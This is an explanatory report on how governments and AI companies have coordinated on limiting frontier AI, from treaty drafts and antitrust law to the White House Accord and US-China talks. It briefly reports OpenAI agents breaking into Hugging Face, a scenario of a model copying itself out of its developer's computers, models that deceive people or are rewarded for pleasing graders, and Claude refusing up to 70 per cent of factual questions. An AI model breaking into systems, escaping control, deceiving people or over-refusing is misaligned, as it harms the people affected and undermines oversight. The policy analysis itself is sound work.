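The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the limits once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Other possible conditions are agreement among experts that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project.

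Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* compares conditions for ending an agreement. None of the past treaties it examines, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement, lists achievements that would end the treaty. Finke grades seven options on four criteria: how accurately the condition shows that the danger has passed, how easily governments could verify it, how much sovereignty it leaves them, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent. Finke gives the most weight to accuracy, followed by sovereignty.

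| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No incidents of harm from AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
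| Progress in safety research and social preparation | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition that a new body sets later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Forming a global project is a poor test of whether to end a halt, though a merger could still be a sensible way to organise development afterwards. The test does well on verifiability because governments could easily tell whether the project existed. It does less well on accuracy because the project's existence would not show that anyone knew how to make superintelligence safe. The original limits would still apply to everyone else, and the project's managers would need their own rules for deciding when to train a larger model. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out.

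Finke recommends keeping the limits for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members did not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave with four months' notice. The draft sets this period because the fastest frontier data centre to date took about four months to build. A shorter notice period might leave the remaining members exposed, while a longer one could let an outsider catch up with a member that was trying to leave.

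The two designs favor different governments. Under Finke's, a government that wanted to resume the race could refuse every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. The MIRI draft requires consensus to loosen the limits, so either the United States or China could keep them in place indefinitely, even after most experts thought it safe to proceed.

### If the early stages stall

Governments might sign the declaration, exchange a few reports and stop there. Scher and colleagues reply that arms control has usually developed in stages, and governments can take the early steps before they have the political will for a full treaty. That is a good reason to begin, but it does not explain what would lead governments to move from voluntary reports to a ban. A promise about cyberattacks requires little sacrifice, and an annual disclosure gives each side only one chance a year to see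 whether the other is honest.

Delay would also weaken the treaty. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the computing power needed for a dangerous model would fall by a factor of 27 during three years of talks. Governments would then have to monitor clusters less powerful than a single H100 to provide the same protection as a limit of 16 H100s. The draft leaves some margin for progress, but probably not that much. MIRI says phasing in the treaty would build trust, but warns that a longer wait makes secret research harder to prevent.

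AI that does research is a further problem. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because they thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence merely by running. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty took effect. Inspectors would then have to monitor what existing models do as well as what companies train. AI systems are easier to copy and harder to find than human researchers, though monitoring them closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections.

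### Whether a halt needs more trust than a merger

American and Chinese researchers would work side by side in a merged project, whereas under a halt each country would keep its chips and experts and could try to restart, secretly or openly. According to the draft's figures, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. At that rate, they could complete a run a thousand times larger in about four months. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough. They note that destroying the chips and the factories would make a restart take a decade or more, but would also deprive people of AI services they already use.

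A merger would still require verification, because either partner could run a second project in secret. It would also give each country access to the other's best models, which is why Trump rejected a joint venture. A halt exposes fewer secrets but requires more confidence in the inspectors. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, a halt would also mean the United States giving up its lead, however thorough the inspections.

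MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) answers that a serious enough threat can unite rivals who do not trust each other. Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. But Japan was an outside enemy, whereas in an AI halt the danger would come from the members' own projects, and a government that doubted the risk might see cheating as a way to win. MIRI concedes that the threat may not look clear, external or even defeatable, but expects it to become clearer with time.

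### If a crisis comes first

A disaster or near miss might persuade governments to adopt the final limits before completing the early stages. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) treats this as a realistic opportunity. It does not expect countries to go straight to the treaty "from a standing start", but notes that political will often seems absent until it suddenly appears. One of the main reasons to write the treaty now is to have a text ready when that happens.

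The treaty text might be finished before inspectors are ready to check compliance. The plan to register the largest clusters on the first day assumes that governments have already been tracking every cluster of more than 1,000 H100s, trained inspectors and begun installing cameras. Without that work, intelligence agencies could probably still find the largest data centres within days or weeks, but nobody would have tested a way to verify what their chips were doing. Secure monitoring devices built into the chips might take another two to five years to develop. The treaty would require operators to shut down whatever inspectors could not check, so a sudden halt could stop many ordinary AI services along with the dangerous training.

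The early stages could be worthwhile even if they built little trust. Two governments that still suspected each other but had counted their chips and tested their inspection methods could impose a halt in a crisis with far less disruption than two that had only talked.

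## How AI companies have coordinated, 2018 to 2026

AI companies can begin coordinating without a treaty. OpenAI made the boldest promise in its April 2018 charter, which said it would stop competing with another developer that came close to building AGI first and would help that developer instead. Companies have since promised one another much less. They have agreed to test models, publish safety policies, share warnings and hire auditors, but each keeps its own staff, chips and products.

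### OpenAI's promise to step aside

The pledge in OpenAI's charter covers only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". OpenAI suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and would settle the details in case-by-case agreements. The pledge is in effect a conditional merger, though the charter does not specify who would own or run the result.

Only OpenAI can trigger this merger, because it judges whether the conditions hold. It could decide that the other project is not careful enough, that the project's chance of success is only 45 per cent, or that OpenAI is ahead. When several companies are roughly level, each can believe that it will finish first, and the pledge never applies. The other project would also have to accept the help, which would mean showing its work to a competitor's staff.

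Until 2025, the operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial arm put the charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring and whose members include a former employee. OpenAI then turned the arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. OpenAI's original plan for the change did not mention the charter.

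The attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new company to commit to the principles in OpenAI's charter as a condition of not opposing the restructuring. The memorandum signed by the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company to publish the charter as the principles it will use. Delaware News (2025) lists a similar commitment to use those principles in carrying out the mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in the Delaware office calling this "one of the key concessions that we got".

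The campaigners also point out that the pledge is not in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, where they say it would have to be to bind the company legally. The attorneys general could probably go to court if OpenAI withdrew the charter altogether. A court order requiring OpenAI to help a competitor seems much less likely, because the charter lets OpenAI decide which competitors deserve help.

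*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, set out five principles for OpenAI and left out the pledge to step aside. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer do so. That slightly overstates the change, since OpenAI still had the charter on its website in August and the agreements with the attorneys general still refer to it. But the new wording is weaker. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it goes further, which a company can do while remaining a competitor.

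### Smaller promises, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 seven companies promised the Biden administration that they would let outsiders test their models before release, share information about risks and label AI-generated content. Tech Monitor's *White House secures AI safety commitment* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other companies joined later. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen of the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their promises. The average was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83. For protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security they chose not to describe, but their competitors had no way of knowing that.

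Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and common practices. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. The agreement gives their safety staff a reason to keep meeting, which Adler and Barnett would count as a way of building trust. But the members share this information privately, so outsiders cannot tell how much they share, and the forum cannot punish a member that withholds it.

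The companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen of them, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised governments that they would each publish a policy stating which risks they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The policies were due by February 2025. By the end of that year, twenty companies had signed the commitments, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published policies. Musk's company xAI had only a draft by the deadline and finished its policy in August. That same month, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of the safety testing. Google said it had kept its commitments.

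Each company also sets its own threshold and may change it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that the leading companies firmly promise in their policies to withhold models that lack the required safeguards. But Anthropic has noted that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without them. This is a trust dilemma, since Anthropic will hold back as long as the others do. Its position is candid and perhaps reasonable, but it means that one careless developer can lead others to weaken their standards.

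In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and they published the results in August. Each switched off some of its outer safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, apparently because it was unsure of the answers. Each company let its main competitor publish unflattering findings about it, but all the models were already on sale, so neither company gave away a secret or delayed a product.

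The two companies have found it harder to formalize such testing. Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (September 2026) reported that they had dropped a deal to test each other's models after it reached the contracts stage. They were not on friendly terms at the time, and Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come later without their intense rivalry.

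### Which promises could break antitrust law

Testing a competitor's model is fairly safe legally, but agreeing with a competitor to delay releases is not. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts weigh the benefits and harms of many kinds of cooperation, but they usually condemn agreements among competitors to fix prices or limit output, whatever the motive.

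Safety is a poor defence in an antitrust case. In the 1970s a society of professional engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and the engineers could not argue that competition was harmful. AI companies that defended a joint slowdown on safety grounds would have to explain why their case was different.

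The table gives a rough ranking of the risks, inferred from these general rules.

| What the companies do | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby together for a safety law | Very low | Courts protect joint appeals to government |
| Copy a competitor's safety practice independently | Low | There is no agreement |
| Share reports of incidents and vulnerabilities | Low, if the reports leave out prices and release plans | Customers benefit and competition continues |
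| Set common safety standards | Moderate | Large companies could write standards that shut out small ones |
| Refuse to deal with developers that ignore the standards | High | It resembles a group boycott |
| Agree to delay models or limit training | High | It restricts output |

OpenAI's charter pledge would belong near the bottom of this table. If OpenAI carried it out through an agreement with the other developer, a company would be leaving the market under a deal with its competitor.

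Amodei published his plan for slowing AI on the weekend of 12 September 2026 and said that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that two or three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. By 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow development. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

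The consumers will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Since a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, showing that competitors behaved alike has not been enough, and each company can say that it decided independently. But even a weak case may discourage further meetings, because plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit can collect three times their losses.

Amodei wants the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan to cooperate, though its answer does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. Companies can also register a joint research venture under a federal law that makes courts weigh the venture's benefits and limits damages to actual losses. Both options would suit shared testing better than a joint pause.

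To pause AI development together, companies would probably need an antitrust exemption from Congress, which passed one in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. The president could also use the Defense Production Act, which gives companies an antitrust defence for joining voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. Officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to help companies coordinate medical supplies. Without supervision, an exemption could let the largest companies protect their profits in the name of safety. Congress could avoid this problem by setting a legal limit on the pace of development, since companies would then not need an agreement with each other.

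### Starting with whoever is willing

Mengesha is more concerned with what happens after something goes wrong than with the pace of development. The leading companies' policies describe how each will prevent a disaster, but the companies have no agreed plan for responding to one together, which is the coordination gap of the title. Preparing a response is expensive for the company that does it, while everyone benefits, so each company has a reason to leave the work to others.

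The proposed remedy is a public registry of plans. An independent panel would choose scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to improve itself further. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and contradictions in the plans, and the participants would rehearse them.

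Such a plan could have been useful in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI might have committed to warn any outside victim within an hour. A cloud provider might have committed to cut off the agents, and other developers might have committed to check whether their own agents were behaving the same way. None of them would have had to slow their research.

Mengesha argues that a few willing participants should start coordinating first. A worldwide system would require governments and companies that distrust one another to agree on which threats matter and how to enforce the rules. A single country, two allied governments or a group of companies could start sooner and, if their procedures were compatible, connect them later as trust grew. Even two companies would benefit from knowing how each would react in an emergency. Mengesha cites an experiment, modelled on climate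 change, in which players had to jointly contribute enough money to prevent a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know how much would be enough, although they would all have preferred to prevent the catastrophe.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend sequential membership, in which a small group sets demanding rules before others join, while Mengesha asks only for procedures that fit together. Mengesha's approach makes joining easier, but companies could have compatible plans for years without making any of them stricter.

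Mengesha acknowledges that companies could also file impressive plans they had no intention of carrying out. One answer in the paper is a bond that a company forfeits if its trigger occurs and it fails to act. The bond would have to be large. If a company could earn $2 billion by ignoring its plan and had an even chance of getting caught, a bond of less than $4 billion would leave cheating profitable on average.

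### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's three-step plan of September 2026 also starts with those willing to take part, and its steps overlapped, as he had said they might. By November, he reported, evaluators had begun working with Anthropic, six companies had signed the White House Accord, and the United States had arranged an incident hotline with China.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it, while training continues. He saw little point in a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study such behaviour. He believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger.

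The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. A test just before release can miss a decision made months earlier, such as rewarding a model for pleasing its grader. An evaluator who works on site is more likely to notice such a decision.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the plan. Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If Anthropic already does the audits it wants the government to require, the requirement burdens its competitors more.

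Karpf's best argument is that the evaluators would lack power and independence. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors to be there, and a bank that obstructs them risks heavy fines. Evaluators invited by a company have no such power. Karpf also asks who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the AI industry paid evaluators that much, they would depend on the companies they were judging. If they earned a fifth as much, many would eventually apply for jobs at those companies. He expects something like the relationship between Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company's misleading accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

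He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR, which Amodei suggests as an evaluator, has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. This weakness is serious but perhaps not fatal, because if Anthropic dismissed its evaluators, its competitors would probably hear about it and could draw their own conclusions. The greater danger is that the evaluators would stay but be shown less, or would soften their reports to keep their access.

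Two months later Amodei moved somewhat closer to his critics' position by proposing five principles for legislation that would make embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of AI development compulsory. Such a law would give the evaluators the authority Karpf says they lack. It would not settle how they are paid unless Congress also provided the money, perhaps through a fee on the companies. The main regulator of America's national banks already pays its examiners from fees on the banks.

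In the meantime, Amodei relies on other companies copying Anthropic. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This has a legal advantage, since a company that copies a competitor to attract staff has not made an agreement with it. But it works best for practices that recruits can see and like. A company that delayed a profitable model might lose staff to one that did not.

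### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 nearly two dozen technology executives had lunch with Trump at the White House, as Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the accord. Only four of these companies had been among the original seven in 2023, and Amazon and Microsoft, which had, did not sign. The text describes four layers of control:

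1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, especially in relation to cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

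The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it contains no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and sets up no certification system. But the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS.

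The accord does not say who may act as an auditor. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that it sets no common testing method either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, explains that a company could therefore hire a firm that had helped design its controls, limit the audit to a few minor risks, and present the favourable report as proof that its models were safe. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors and public disclosure of their business ties. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but her example is plausible.

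Politics also affects the supply of evaluators. Eastland writes that officials had distrusted many of the best-qualified groups because of their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. David Sacks, who used to direct Trump's AI policy and attended the lunch, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Companies might therefore choose auditors who are acceptable to the White House but know less about AI.

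For two months the promises had no dates. On 3 December the signatories met the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs, and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team, appoint an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls |
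| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors check compliance |

None of these deadlines had arrived by early December, though Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to independent evaluators before they signed. The accord requires little at first. Companies can hire their auditors a month before they have any minimum standards to audit, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The wording on the board committee is weaker still, because the companies only "will aim" to have it meet, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

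Even so, the meeting added a task force to follow up on commitments, which the 2023 pledges had lacked at first. The task force sets dates and can ask in January who has missed them. Companies may also take an unenforceable promise more seriously if they have to answer questions from the director of national intelligence. But the task force's influence depends on the administration's continued interest, and the next president could disband it.

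### The cryptography statement

Two days after that meeting, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement saying that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They did not publicly name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and both moved up their own deadlines for adopting newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027. Reuters reported that companies and officials at the 3 December meeting had repeated the government's view that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

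The two companies acted together on an important matter soon after failing to agree on a testing contract. Neither gained access to the other's models or gave up control of its research. Their shared interest probably helped, since criminals could have used a method of attack published by either company against both companies and their customers. They also did not have to invent a procedure, because security researchers have long warned the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public. An agreement to keep a dangerous technique secret also does not raise prices or keep a product off the market.

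Slowing the research itself was evidently harder. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their work on cryptography and leave further research to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their statement, the companies announced new safeguards and limits on access to the findings, but no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing such research because nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Two companies can keep a secret only until a third makes the same discovery, so this kind of cooperation would soon have to include Google and, before long, developers in China.

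### What the companies have risked

A promise builds trust if a company that secretly planned to race would be reluctant to keep it. The accord's first deadlines do little to build trust by that standard, because a reckless company could form a team, hire a friendly auditor and publish a timetable without delaying a single model. The auditors' reports also go to the company's own board. Unless the company chooses to share them, its competitors, who need to know whether it is safe to slow down, will learn only that an audit took place.

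The Seoul commitments look more demanding because they could oblige a company to abandon a model, though a company that writes its own threshold can set it at a level it never expects its models to reach. OpenAI's pledge to step aside would require the greatest sacrifice, so it would be extremely convincing if OpenAI acted on it, but so far the company has given up nothing by making it.

Admitting embedded evaluators is the most promising of these steps. A company with something to hide takes a real risk when it lets outsiders watch its training runs. If many untrustworthy companies would refuse that risk, admitting evaluators with full access is good evidence that a company can be trusted. But if the company chooses the evaluators, limits what they see and approves what they publish, nearly every untrustworthy company would admit them too, and competitors would learn almost nothing about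 whether the company can be trusted.

Anthropic and its competitors could make the arrangement more convincing without merging or waiting for Congress. They could let evaluators publish their findings without permission, give them contracts that the company cannot end early, and allow competitors a say in choosing them. The evaluators could then confirm that a company had taken a costly step, such as delaying a large training run by a month while safety tests continue. If two companies agreed on that delay, the Sherman Act would again be a concern. One company could still delay alone and invite the others to follow, as Kennedy did when he stopped atmospheric nuclear tests, but it would have to accept the loss if nobody did.

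## How governments have coordinated on AI, 2023 to 2026

Governments can coordinate without worrying about antitrust law, and they can turn their agreements into rules that companies must obey, but from 2023 to 2026 they mostly chose not to make such rules. Countries that already trusted one another, such as Britain, Canada and Japan, compared their tests of AI models and signed a treaty with large exemptions. Only the members of the European Union, which had shared laws and a court for decades, set up a common regulator that could fine AI companies. The American and Chinese governments, which trust each other much less, agreed to keep talking and to warn each other of serious incidents.

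| Arrangement | Participants | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Nobody |
| Council of Europe convention, open for signature since September 2024 | European states and others, including Canada and Japan | Each country, within its own territory |
| Network of AI institutes, launched in November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Nobody |
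| EU AI Office, with fines from August 2026 | The 27 EU members | The European Commission and the EU's courts |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The United States and China | Nobody |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | The G20 group of large economies | Not yet settled |

### From a declaration to joint tests

Britain invited China as well as its own allies to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit's declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. The signatories promised to study these risks together and develop policies to deal with them, while accepting that national approaches might differ. They set no limits on AI and appointed no one to check whether they kept their promises.

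Governments could sign the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 without changing anything they did, so their signatures were weak evidence of which governments others could rely on. Still, the United States and China had both accepted the same text on AI risk. The Bletchley summit also led to an international scientific report chaired by Yoshua Bengio and to further summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

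At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did too little to address national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech against excessive regulation. Neither country expected a war with France, but governments that meet Deutsch's conditions for a lasting peace can still disagree about how to regulate a technology, and an election can change a government's position.

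Technical cooperation held up better. Britain and the United States each created an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them. The institutes examined whether the models could help with biological research or cyberattacks. Because such results are sensitive, this work took more trust than signing a declaration.

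In November 2024, officials from nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. For their first joint exercise, specialists tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, multilingual ability, and how often it gave answers that a supplied text did not support. In 2025 members tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

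These exercises address the problem that two laboratories can give the same model the same questions and get different scores, because they worded the instructions differently or one allowed more attempts. If inspectors from two countries cannot agree on what a model can do, they cannot enforce a rule that depends on its abilities. Common measurements would therefore be useful under almost any later treaty.

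The network's members have since become less willing to talk about safety. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that describes its work fairly well, with Britain as its coordinator. The American centre also has instructions to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which could include rules written by the EU, another member of the network.

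The network also cannot make a company hand over a model. Even the British institute, probably its best-known member, depends on invitations from companies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes Britain as offering companies the institute's expertise and asking them to be transparent.

### A binding treaty with wide exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, produced the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign it, in September 2024. Parties to the treaty must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks and give people a way to challenge decisions that harm their rights. The treaty takes effect after five signatories have ratified it, including at least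 three members of the Council of Europe.

The treaty leaves out most of what frontier AI companies do. Governments can exempt activities that protect national security, and the treaty does not cover national defence or, in most cases, research on systems not yet in use. It applies directly to public authorities, but each government can choose how to deal with private companies. It has no international inspectors or fines. Members report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss problems and make recommendations.

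A government can learn more about another country's AI from a voluntary test of an unreleased model than it ever will from this treaty, so being legally binding does not by itself make an agreement more useful. Governments often accept a binding text because its exemptions let them carry on as before. The EU's AI Act is binding in a stronger sense, but it needed institutions that had been established long before it.

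### One regulator for 27 countries

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to supervise general-purpose models throughout the EU. This is a merger of regulators, in that national authorities do not set their own safety rules for such models and companies deal with one office instead of 27. But the AI Office builds no frontier models, and companies such as France's Mistral still compete with one another and with American and Chinese developers. The EU also helps pay for shared computing centres, whose users train their own models.

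The AI Act's duties for these companies began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to:

- demand documents and information
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary
- require a company to reduce a serious risk
- restrict a model's sale, or have the company withdraw it from the European market
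- fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

A company with a turnover of €100 billion could thus face a fine of €3 billion. It could ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, but no national government could block the fine by voting in the Council. Models that pose systemic risk receive the closest supervision, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

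The Commission also has a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to meet their duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does. A company that withdraws from the White House Accord has no such legal duty.

Even so, the EU's merged regulator took years to set up. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those during the negotiations, largely in response to ChatGPT, and the law took effect in August 2024. The Commission could not fine the makers of such models until more than five years after the proposal. EU member states already had a common parliament, a common court and decades of practice in enforcing each other's rules. A group that started without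 these would probably need longer.

The AI Office's authority is also limited to the European market. It can keep a dangerous model from customers there, which matters a good deal to companies that want to sell to them, but it cannot stop an American or Chinese company from training a model for use at home.

### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 and then let the talks lapse. The two governments resumed discussions in September 2026 with what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI under their existing trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese. Days later Trump and Xi approved a continuing dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea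 Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* quotes the White House as saying the next exchange would take place by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two sides promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The US and China use different names for the talks. The White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he thinks makes the technology sound fake. It uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, including today's models. China's foreign ministry still writes "AI" and told reporters that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports.

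Trump made clear that he would concede little. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi, by contrast, spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI development under human control. Trump said afterwards that he would rather not integrate the two countries' efforts, explaining, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*). He also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

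Trump's confidence may nevertheless have made the talks possible. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump can approve discussions more easily because he believes the United States is ahead. Chan does not expect an AI arms control treaty in the foreseeable future (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

### What November produced

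On 10 November Bessent said that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later his government tightened its controls on chips, including chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

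Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," he said, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* reports that Trump told Fox News he and Xi both wanted AI rules for safety and would work together on reasonable ones.

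The Chinese account of the meeting is less detailed. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. A Czech news report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, notes that China's foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems. Xi had made a narrower promise in November 2024, when he and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more decisions, but so far only the US government has described it in public.

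The officials' dialogue was due to continue after the summit. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave 27 November as the date both sides had confirmed. It is unclear whether that session took place or, if so, what it produced. Judging by the presidents' meeting, November brought a broader statement of principle but no published procedure for acting on it.

### What would count as an incident

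The incident channel has the most obvious practical use. If agents like the nearly 700 that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got into a Chinese hospital's computers, the Chinese government would have to decide within hours whether this was an attack by the American government, and an early call could help it decide.

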